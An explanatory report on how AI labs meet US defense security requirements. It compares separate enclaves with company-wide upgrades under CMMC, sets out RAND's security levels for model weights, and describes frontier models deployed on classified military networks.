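# Separate Enclaves or Company-Wide Upgrades: How AI Labs Meet Defense Security Requirements

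## Two ways to meet a defense security requirement

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, requires its suppliers to protect the information that it shares with them or that they produce for it. For most suppliers, this means protecting material such as drawings and test results. An AI lab, a company that develops large AI models, also has a valuable secret of its own, its model weights.

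Model weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why thieves would want them. The weights embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only to work out the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and pay for the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

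A lab that sells to the department can meet its security requirements in two ways. It can build an enclave, a set of systems, staff and sites that it separates from the rest of the company and runs under stricter security rules. Or it can make an enterprise-wide upgrade, applying those rules to the whole company, including systems that never touch government data. An assessor then checks the systems inside the assessment boundary, the line around everything that must meet the requirement. The assessment does not cover the security of systems outside it.

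### From a few cleared people to the whole company

The choice is a matter of degree. The smallest step is to send a few employees with security clearances to work on government premises, which barely changes the lab's own network. A larger step is to set up a separate network for government work, with its own accounts, computers and administrators. Engineers would call this a security domain, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a domain that implements a security policy under a single authority. Some contractors go further and put their defense business in a separate legal entity. The most extensive option is to put the whole company under the stricter rules. Enclaves can also be nested. DoD guidance for CMMC, the department's certification scheme for contractors, gives the example of a more restrictive data enclave within a larger one.

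ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, compares the trade-offs of these arrangements in its advice to defense contractors. Bringing the whole enterprise into scope saves a company from running two environments, but much more of the company must comply, and some routine system changes start to affect compliance. An enclave reduces how much must comply, but building, monitoring and maintaining the separation takes considerable engineering work. ISACA also warns that small engineering decisions can slowly push an enclave's boundary beyond what the company planned and budgeted for. A separate legal entity limits how much of the organization the rules touch, but it duplicates operations and adds legal complexity.

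ISACA advises companies to choose based on the share of revenue that comes from contracts involving sensitive government information, how intertwined their defense and commercial systems are, and what they can sustain. For a lab with mostly commercial customers, the revenue test favors a small enclave. The test of how intertwined the systems are is harder to apply, because the lab usually wants to sell the government much the same model it sells to everyone else. The lab can keep the government's data fairly separate from its commercial business, but the model itself still comes from that business.

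The department treats an enclave as a legitimate way to meet the requirement. DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) quotes NIST's reasoning that isolating the government's information can protect it adequately without the company having to raise its security beyond what its own missions, operations and assets require. The company is left to judge how much security its own assets need, including its model weights.

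### What the rules protect

Defense security rules are traditionally tied to the government's information, which falls into three broad levels. The lowest is unclassified information with no special controls. Next is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The CUI regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, binds companies only indirectly, through their agreements with agencies. The highest level is classified information, which officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its disclosure could damage national security.

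A lab's commercial weights fit none of these bands very well. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* counts as CUI information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or from work for one. Weights that a lab trains on its own account for the general market seem to fall under that exclusion. The exclusion might not cover a model that a lab trains under a government contract or tunes on an agency's data.

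A lab also cannot classify its weights itself. The eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the federal rules on industrial security, limits the initial decision to classify information to government officials with written authority. A lab can therefore pass every check on its handling of government information even if no assessor examines the systems that hold its weights, its most valuable secret.

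### Clearances, secure rooms and government clouds

Before a company can work with classified information, it needs a facility clearance, the government's determination that it may access such information up to a certain level. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need the access for a legitimate government purpose. Its senior manager, facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program must all be eligible for access. Heavy foreign ownership or influence can make a company ineligible.

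The cleared "facility" may be an entire corporation, a subsidiary, a division or a single location, according to the eCFR definitions. Under the eCFR provisions on eligibility, the government processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, but if it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. A lab could therefore keep most of its business outside the cleared entity but might still have to involve some of its top management. Even with a clearance, the company needs separate approval to store classified material.

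A cleared employee is someone whom the government has found eligible for access to classified information, or whose case it is still processing. Before seeing any classified information, an eligible employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Classified material that does not fit in an approved safe, such as a rack of servers, goes into a secure room that meets the government's safeguarding rules, called a closed area in the eCFR.

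A lab can shift part of this work to a supplier by using an authorized government cloud, a cloud service that the government has approved for its data after a security review. For CUI, the DoD guide requires cloud providers to meet the standards of FedRAMP, the federal authorization program for cloud services. A lab that offers its model through such a cloud can serve government users on infrastructure that another company secured, and may have to change very little in its own systems.

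### Following one set of weights

Following a single model through a lab shows the effect of these arrangements more clearly. The lab trains the model's weights on a training cluster, which is a set of linked accelerators, storage and management systems. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and a late checkpoint can be nearly as useful as the finished model. Researchers then load the weights into the research environment, which consists of the code, checkpoints, experiment tools and accounts that staff and AI agents use to develop models.

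Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk, that labs sometimes still kept copies of model weights outside data centers, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to do this less. Labs also run their models for their own staff and, on many more servers, for paying customers.

The government receives its copy of a model late in this sequence. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared by scientists from three national laboratories. By August 2025, Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). These laboratories do nuclear weapons work for the Department of Energy, so Venado is not a Department of Defense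 system, but model weights reach both kinds of system the same way.

| Stop | What is there | Does an enclave for government work cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Weights as training changes them | No |
| Checkpoint storage | Snapshots and finished weights | No |
| Research environment | Copies for tuning and testing | Only if staff tune a government version inside the enclave |
| Internal use | Copies that serve the lab's staff and AI agents | No |
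| Commercial service | Copies on the servers that answer customers | No |
| Government network | The copy for government users | Yes |

An enclave may protect its copy of the weights very well, along with the government's questions, documents and results. This protection is valuable, and it is what the government asked for. But a government deployment adds a copy to defend without removing any of the others, and a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, and notes that such copies expose the weights even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

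Labs also have more than model weights to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Some can leak in a brief conversation. Securing a set of files can't contain that kind of knowledge, so the security of the research environment matters even where the weights are safe.

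### RAND's five security levels

RAND offers a common scale for how well a system protects weights. Each level names the attackers that the system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2: most professional but opportunistic attackers, who spend moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
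- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, among them many intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful of these.

The levels are cumulative. They apply to systems rather than whole companies, so a lab may protect its government copy at one level and its checkpoints at another. RAND meant its lists of measures as a rough guide. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

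Several of RAND's security levels include defense standards. SL3 includes the measures of NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting CUI on contractors' systems. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material and sensitive compartmented information, a subset of classified intelligence with its own access controls. This overlap gives some reason to hope that defense work will improve a lab's security more widely. A lab that has built an enclave has staff who know these standards and contacts in the national security agencies, whose help RAND thought a lab would probably need to reach SL5. Both could help the lab protect its training cluster. But a requirement that covers only the enclave doesn't oblige the lab to use them this way, and SP 800-171 controls on a separate government network don't protect checkpoints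 stored elsewhere.

AI labs are still far from SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Labs do not publish their levels, but in May 2025 Thiergart gave her own informal estimate that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She co-leads a group that wants US labs to be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The group's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft security standard for AI data centers that aims at SL5.

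Thiergart gave several reasons why a lab does not run its whole business like a classified program. A large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, and labs cannot easily replace them. Clearances take too long for the pace of the industry, and the strict compartments of government programs would reduce productivity too much. Some of RAND's experts nevertheless insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that better interfaces could ease the conflict between security and access by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

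### Three questions for every requirement

Which of a lab's systems a defense security requirement covers depends on what triggers the requirement and where the assessment boundary falls. A rule that applies to government data will usually not cover the training cluster, but a rule that names model weights may cover it even if the lab never handles a classified document.

A lab pays for duplicate systems if it builds a separate enclave, or for a wider upgrade if it applies the requirement across the company. In either case, it can hand some of the work to a cloud provider, which can then charge the government. The choice also affects employees, since a citizenship requirement in a small enclave applies only to the few people who work there, while the same requirement across the lab could exclude many of its researchers.

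A certificate or a new government contract is weak evidence that security has improved where a lab makes its model weights. Better evidence would be that fewer people and AI agents can read the weights, that the lab has deleted stray copies, or that large transfers out of the cluster now need a second person's approval.

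## Cybersecurity certification of ordinary defense contractors

The best-documented cases of companies choosing between an enclave and a company-wide upgrade come from the Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Most of these companies make parts or provide services, and few hold a secret as valuable as a frontier model. But an AI lab that accepts the same kind of contract must follow the same rules, and it can use the same methods to keep most of its business outside the assessment.

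### What Level 2 requires

CMMC has three levels, and the information a company handles determines which one applies. Level 1 protects federal contract information, the routine nonpublic material that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 protects CUI, and companies must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. At Level 3, the department's own assessors audit the company.

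The 110 requirements cover access to systems, logging, staff training, incident response and much else. An assessor breaks them into parts called assessment objectives, of which ISACA counts 320. For the requirement to limit access to authorized users, for example, the assessor checks whether the company has identified those users and, separately, whether its systems keep everyone else out. The company writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each requirement.

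Depending on the contract, a company demonstrates Level 2 compliance by assessing itself or by hiring an authorized private assessor. Either way, a separate clause in the department's contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires the company to apply the NIST standard to CUI and to report cyber incidents that involve it. CMMC adds a check that the company has done so.

### Which machines the assessment covers

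A company defines the system it wants assessed, and it can define several systems at different levels. *A Vault With No Treasure* (Camejo, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, explains how the Level 2 rules sort a company's devices into categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Possible example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Devices that process, store or transmit CUI | A server on which staff analyze DoD documents |
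| Security protection asset | Devices that provide security for the others in scope | The login system that controls access to that server |
| Contractor risk managed asset | Roughly, devices that can connect to a CUI asset over the network | An engineer's workstation on the same network |
| Specialized asset | Equipment that handles CUI but cannot meet the requirements | A test device that the government supplied |
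| Out-of-scope asset | Devices that fit none of these categories and have no connection to CUI assets | A training cluster on a separate network |

To take a machine out of scope, a company must keep CUI off it, avoid using it to secure CUI assets, and separate it physically or logically from those assets. The company could then run the machine with weak passwords and no logging and still pass Level 2, although the basic Level 1 requirements apply if the machine holds federal contract information.

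An exception in the rules also makes enclaves much easier to use by letting employees work with CUI from their ordinary computers through a virtual desktop. The virtual desktop session runs inside the enclave and exchanges only screen images, keystrokes and mouse movements with the employee's computer. If the company configures the session so that no CUI can reach that computer in any other form, the computer stays out of scope.

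Security tools are harder to keep out of scope. If a company uses its existing login, logging and patching systems to protect the enclave, those systems come into scope and must meet the standard. The company can avoid this by building duplicates inside the enclave, at extra cost. Camejo treats the choice as a business decision that a company can make tool by tool. For an AI lab, the choice would also affect the security of the weights. A better company-wide login system would control access to the research environment as well as the enclave, so sharing tools rather than duplicating them is probably the most direct way for CMMC to improve a lab's security beyond its government work.

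Outside suppliers can also fall within the assessment. CMMC requires cloud providers that handle CUI to meet FedRAMP requirements at the Moderate level or its equivalent. This rule would presumably apply to a lab that hosts a model for defense contractors who put CUI in their prompts. The lab would then have to secure the service that receives the prompts, but not the cluster that trained the model. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense law calls for extending CMMC to AI.

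### A phase-in that stopped after the first phase

The department introduced CMMC in 2020 and originally intended outside assessors to check contractors before they could receive certain awards. A 2021 review cut the scheme from five levels to three and let many more companies assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. After several years of rulemaking, the department published the program rule on October 15, 2024, and it took effect that December (Federal Register, 2025). The requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, under a four-phase schedule described in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

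| Planned start | Requirement | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| November 10, 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 for applicable contracts | Suspended |
| 2027 | Level 3 certification | Suspended |
| 2028 | All applicable requirements in all contract awards | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, DoD suspended everything after the first phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the scheme. DoD argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside Level 2 certification and for Level 3 from solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next amended them. A binding acquisition memo of September 3 confirmed the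 change. DoD still enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and some government-led assessments, and companies can still volunteer for an outside assessment.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that the review had drawn more than 1,100 written responses and that over half favored pausing and reforming CMMC. She also said that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at one point in time, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18.

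A lab entering the defense market in late 2026 must therefore generally meet the full Level 2 standard for any CUI it handles, but the department will usually accept the lab's own assessment. Because of the suspension, proving compliance costs less for both separate enclaves and company-wide upgrades. The suspension does not change the scoping rules, so the lab is as free as before to exclude its training cluster.

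### The arithmetic of a smaller boundary

A simple formula captures most of the financial choice:

**Total cost = fixed cost + (cost per person × people in scope) + friction**

The fixed cost includes the security plan, the assessment and the basic security tools. The cost per person includes software licenses, secured devices and training. Friction is the time people lose by working across a boundary, for example when they switch between two accounts or wait for approval to move a file. A company that puts everyone under the same rules avoids this friction because it has no internal boundary, but it pays the cost per person for its entire staff.

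Take an invented firm with 400 employees, 40 of whom handle CUI. Upgrading the whole company costs $200,000 plus $3,000 for each employee. An enclave has a higher fixed cost of $300,000, because the firm must build the separation and duplicate some tools. It also costs more per person, $5,000 including friction, but only for the people inside:

- Whole company: $200,000 + (400 × $3,000) = $1.4 million
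- Enclave: $300,000 + (40 × $5,000) = $500,000

The enclave saves $900,000, but the savings shrink as more people need access to CUI. The two options cost the same when 220 people, or 55 percent of the staff, need access ($300,000 + $5,000 × 220 = $1.4 million). Above that number, upgrading everyone would cost less.

Friction is the hardest of these figures to estimate. If the enclave cost $10,000 per person instead of $5,000, the break-even point would fall to 110 people. With only 40 people inside, however, the enclave would remain cheaper until the cost per person reached $27,500. A firm with a small, self-contained defense team can therefore greatly underestimate friction and still save money with an enclave.

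The formula counts the cost of compliance but not the benefit of making the other 360 employees' systems more secure. If those systems hold payroll records and marketing plans, the omission may not matter much. But an AI lab's other systems hold its weights, checkpoints and research code, and protecting them could be worth far more than an enclave saves on compliance. A lab that considers only compliance costs will tend to pick the enclave anyway.

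### What real contractors pay

According to Camejo, the department estimates that an outside Level 2 certification costs $104,000 to $118,000 every three years. This covers the certification process but not the cost of implementing the 110 requirements and continuing to meet them, so it is little help in estimating the price of an enclave or a company-wide upgrade.

Other official estimates are much higher. When the department announced the suspension, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessment and about $388,600 for those that can assess themselves. These figures probably differ from the department's earlier estimate because they include different costs.

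The fixed cost is hardest on very small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told Congress he was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay an assessor and fix any problems. That comes to almost $40,000 per person. Narrowing the boundary can't help much when the whole company is already that small. A large AI lab could spread the same fixed cost over many more people, so the added cost of each person covered and friction would matter more in its choice.

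The direct comparisons between enclaves and company-wide upgrades come from firms that sell related services. *Defense Contractors*, by SingerLewak, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on choosing enclaves, estimates that a managed enclave cuts first-year costs by 40 to 60 percent. For a small or midsize contractor, it puts the cost at $40,000 to $165,000 for the enclave and $75,000 to $300,000 or more for the whole company. It estimates that the enclave would be ready for assessment in four to five months, compared with 12 to 18 months for the whole company. The firm attributes these ranges to "published industry data" from 2025 and 2026 but doesn't name the data or give a sample size.

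Laughton (2025), in *Why a CMMC Enclave Might Be the Smartest Move for Your Business*, writes that certifying the whole company "sometimes" costs two to three times as much as an enclave, so an enclave would save about 50 to 67 percent. Laughton is an executive at Coalfire, a security firm that designs enclaves, and bases the figure on the firm's calculations with clients. She does not say how many clients were involved, how the costs were calculated, or how often the saving is smaller.

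Enclaves also vary widely in price. *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors* (2026), by the risk advisory firm Kroll, estimates five-year costs for a small business with ten people who handle CUI. The estimates are $200,000 to $400,000 for a managed enclave that staff reach through virtual desktops, and $400,000 to more than $1 million for a dedicated environment in a government cloud. These figures are rough, since Kroll calls its cost model illustrative and says it designed the model for advocacy. Kroll also says that companies that run software development pipelines or process data on a large scale may need the more advanced, expensive cloud designs. An AI lab does both, so its enclave could cost much more than the email and file-sharing setups that many contractors use.

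Lazarus Alliance's *CMMC Enclave vs Enterprise* (2026) measures the time and paperwork that assessments require, not their cost. The company, an authorized assessor, analyzed 47 formal Level 2 assessments that it completed between January 2025 and June 2026. Thirty-one covered an enclave and 16 covered a whole enterprise or several sites. The median assessment took 17 business days. Assessments of well-prepared enclaves often took around 11, while the wider assessments more often took 26 or more. The enclave assessments also needed less evidence and left fewer unresolved problems.

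However, these companies chose their own boundaries, and those that chose enclaves may have had simpler businesses or tidier data to begin with. Lazarus Alliance also does not give separate averages for the two groups. Its results, like the advisers' estimates, are consistent with fewer systems taking less work to secure and check, but they give a lab little basis for predicting how much an enclave would save it.

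### Liability for what a company attests

Contractors also have a legal reason to keep the boundary small. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. A contractor may be making such a claim if it bills the department while knowing it has not met its contract's security terms.

The government can bring a False Claims Act case over a contractor's cybersecurity without showing that anyone stole data. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies lacked required security plans for long periods, failed to implement some controls and submitted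 inaccurate assessments. It also alleged that they stored protected engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. It did not allege a cyberattack or data breach.

This exposure continues while CMMC is on hold. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* warns that the Justice Department could extend its cyber-fraud investigations to false or inaccurate statements by contractors. The suspension may leave some companies more exposed, because they now rely on self-assessments that no outsider checks for mistakes. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

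A smaller boundary should reduce this risk, since the company makes claims about fewer machines and people. The invented firm would have to vouch for the systems of 40 employees instead of 400. But those claims hold only while CUI stays inside the enclave. If an employee saves a controlled drawing to an ordinary company folder, the drawing is then on a system the company has neither secured to the standard nor assessed. A company with an enclave therefore has to monitor the boundary as carefully as the systems within it.

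For an AI lab, liability is a better argument against certifying the training cluster than against securing it. The lab could apply the NIST requirements to the cluster as an internal policy and leave the cluster out of the system it certifies to the government. The lab would gain much of the security benefit without making additional promises to the department. Outsiders would have less assurance that the lab had done the work, though, because no assessor would check the cluster for CMMC.

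### Certifying an empty enclave

Some contractors build an enclave they don't expect to use. Camejo describes a Level 2 enclave at a subcontractor that handles no CUI as a "vault with no treasure." Under the rules, a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, should require Level 2 from a subcontractor only if the subcontract involves CUI. Camejo says some large primes require outside certification from all their subcontractors because they don't want to keep track of who receives what information.

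A subcontractor can object, but it may lose the work to a competitor that does not. The department estimates that 63 percent of defense contractors need only Level 1. Camejo calculates that as many as 139,201 companies could therefore face a Level 2 audit they don't need. That figure is an upper limit, since he has no count of how many have been told to get one.

For companies that decide to comply, he recommends building the smallest enclave that can pass and leaving the rest of the company as it is. The enclave must contain at least one device that could handle CUI, so that the assessor has something to examine. One design consists of a file-sharing portal, a virtual desktop host, and the security tools needed to protect them. A company can also put the enclave in an approved cloud or, in the simplest version, certify a single workstation with no network connection.

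The 2026 suspension has not ended this pressure. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey of contractors that summer by Redspin, another assessor. Only 23.3 percent of primes were relaxing their Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent were still deciding. Among subcontractors, 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their primes about the pause. Redspin sells assessments and benefits from continued demand, but the results suggest that a subcontractor may need a certificate even when the department no longer asks for one.

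An empty enclave can be legitimate, and the company may meet all 110 requirements within it. The certificate is accurate about the workstation or server that the assessor examined, but the company has spent over $100,000, if the department's estimate is right, to certify a system that protects nothing. An AI lab working under a prime contractor could do the same, and its customers would see a Level 2 certificate even though its weights were no more secure than before.

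### When the whole company is the better boundary

An enclave works best when a company can tell which information needs protection and keep it in one place, which many manufacturers can't do. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the machining company Win-Tech, told Congress that engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing details that suppliers need to make the part. Witnesses at the same hearing said inconsistent CUI markings lead companies to secure entire packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. Lattie said the department's task force had identified clearer marking as the most promising way to reduce how many companies face these costs.

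When CUI is spread widely through a business, a company-wide boundary removes the need to move it between secure and ordinary systems. All employees use the same approved tools for email, files and engineering work, so nobody has to decide which environment a document belongs in, and there is no less secure part of the company for CUI to leak into. Lazarus Alliance says such companies sometimes cannot avoid the wider boundary. SingerLewak promotes enclaves but recommends a company-wide boundary where CUI is deeply embedded in manufacturing or heavily customized older systems.

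A single environment can also be easier to manage because it has no internal boundary that small changes can shift. To keep an enclave's boundary from shifting, ISACA recommends that a change control board, with members from engineering, security, compliance and the business side, review every system change and new supplier before the company goes ahead. These reviews take staff time for as long as the enclave exists. Company-wide compliance also needs change control, but staff don't have to check whether each change lets CUI into an unassessed part of the business.

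Expected growth further strengthens the case for upgrading the whole company. If the invented firm expected to have 250 people working with CUI within a few years, an enclave for them would cost $1.55 million, compared with $1.4 million for upgrading everyone. Starting with a small enclave and expanding it later could cost even more, because the firm might have to replace what it built. Camejo notes that an offline workstation is the least flexible design and that adding new functions to a cloud enclave can be difficult.

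An AI lab could outgrow a small enclave quickly. If only a few employees analyze government documents, the lab may need little more than a secure server and some virtual desktops. If it tunes a model on CUI, the researchers doing the tuning need to use that data with their accelerators, code and experiment tools, so the lab has to either reproduce part of its research environment inside the enclave or bring the existing one up to the standard. The second option would secure systems that the lab also uses for its commercial models, and it becomes more attractive the more the government work resembles the lab's ordinary research.

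## Frontier models on classified networks

An AI lab has less choice with classified work than with CUI. Only cleared people on approved networks may handle classified information, so the lab needs an enclave or a partner that already runs one, even if it tightens security across the rest of the company. It must still decide whether to improve security where it develops the model.

The Defense Department grades its cloud systems by impact level. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The department also uses a Level 7 for more sensitive material but has not defined it in its public announcements.

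In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). At first, only Anthropic's Claude models ran on classified networks. Talks over a follow-up deal broke down because Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted that it allow all lawful uses. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, 2026.

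### What OpenAI published about its agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) appeared the next day. The company says it does not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. Most of the post explains how OpenAI expects to enforce those limits on a network that outsiders cannot see. This explanation is also the fullest public description of how a lab delivers a model for classified use.

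The deployment is cloud-only, so the model runs on data-center servers and not on edge devices, such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI's reason is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The restriction should also help protect the weights, although OpenAI does not make that argument. An adversary would find it much harder to reach a server in a guarded building than to capture a device in the field.

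OpenAI also runs technical safeguards around the model, which it calls a safety stack. These include classifiers, programs that check how people use the model and flag prohibited requests or answers. OpenAI keeps full control over the safeguards and does not supply a version of the model without safety training. It plans to keep updating the classifiers and to verify for itself that the department respects the limits. Both tasks require continued involvement after the model is delivered, so the agreement commits OpenAI to a lasting presence inside the classified environment.

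OpenAI places cleared "forward-deployed" engineers with the customer to help officials use the system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment that would let these engineers work at combatant commands and in overseas theaters. OpenAI's enclave therefore includes employees at military sites as well as any secure offices of its own. Cleared safety and alignment researchers are also supposed to help improve the system over time. OpenAI does not say how many there are or whether they also work on its commercial models.

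The post also does not name the company hosting the model. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses, but had just announced a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft was another possible host, since it had already worked with OpenAI on the Venado deployment at Los Alamos.

The model's weights, safety stack and later updates go into the classified network. Officials' prompts and documents, and the model's answers, generally have to stay there. Unclassified knowledge can leave, such as a researcher's observation that the model misreads a certain kind of table. OpenAI would need some of that knowledge to improve the system, but it has not said who reviews it before it leaves.

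### What has changed since February

On March 2, OpenAI added contract language against deliberate surveillance of people in the United States, including through commercially purchased data. It also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. The department planned a working group with the labs and cloud providers on AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

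The department widened the program on May 1. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which will deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The list includes both model makers and cloud providers, so several companies that could host the labs' models are now under agreement too.

By September, military staff were using OpenAI's models for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting software, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

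OpenAI's stated limits have stayed much the same. It repeated them in its national security principles on July 8, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave them as the company's position in late November. OpenAI's announced changes all concern who may use the model and for what, not the security of its own clusters or research systems.

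### How the other labs compare

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Claude was already on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Working through another company's product spares a lab much of the work of dealing with the military network, because that company already operates there. It also makes the model easy to replace. Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic, and all of the Maven work months earlier. The Intercept reports that a federal judge overturned the supply chain designation in August. Michael said that a separate designation under another law remained in force while an appeals court considered it.

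xAI, now part of SpaceX, also has its Grok model on Maven. Google agreed to classified deployment in May under a contract that gives it no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Microsoft differs from the others because it runs a government cloud itself. SecurityWeek points out that Microsoft and Amazon had worked with the military in classified environments for years, and that it was unclear how much the May agreements changed for them.

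In the table, "not stated" means that neither the companies' and the department's announcements nor the press reports on the deals give the answer.

| Company | Where the model runs | Who holds the clearances | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A cloud that OpenAI has not named; ChatGPT is available in Maven | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers | In: model, safeguards, updates. Out: not stated |
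| Anthropic | Inside Maven, until the department removed it; host not stated | Not stated | In: Claude. Out: not stated |
| xAI | Inside Maven; host not stated | Not stated | In: Grok. Out: not stated |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated, though staff who give classified briefings need them | In: Google's models and briefings. Out: not stated |
| Microsoft | Presumably its own government cloud | Presumably its own cloud staff, among others | In: Microsoft's AI products. Out: not stated |

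OpenAI claims its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, and that other labs have relied mainly on usage policies. Outsiders can't check these claims. The Intercept found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment but no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI. However, it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

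### Delivering a copy of a finished model

In each of these cases, the lab trains a model on its ordinary cluster and then copies it into a government-approved environment. No lab has published its transfer procedure, but the steps are probably similar everywhere. Staff choose a finished version, test it and add a cryptographic signature so the receiving side can detect any later change to the files. Someone with a security clearance carries the files across, or an approved one-way connection transfers them. The host loads them onto servers, and the department tests the service before letting people use it.

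The lab needs cleared staff, a transfer procedure and an agreement with a host. It doesn't need to change its training cluster, because the department approves the system that receives the model. Because the lab uses a cloud that another company secured, it depends on how well that company has separated its government cloud from its ordinary business.

While the government's copy of a model awaits approval for unclassified or classified use, OpenAI can keep releasing models to everyone else. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that OpenAI would put ChatGPT on the department's platform for unclassified work. In June the company expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The service, which handles nothing above CUI, launched on August 31, almost seven months after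 the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before the launch. Approval for classified networks once took 18 months or more and now takes less than three months, according to industry participants cited by PYMNTS.

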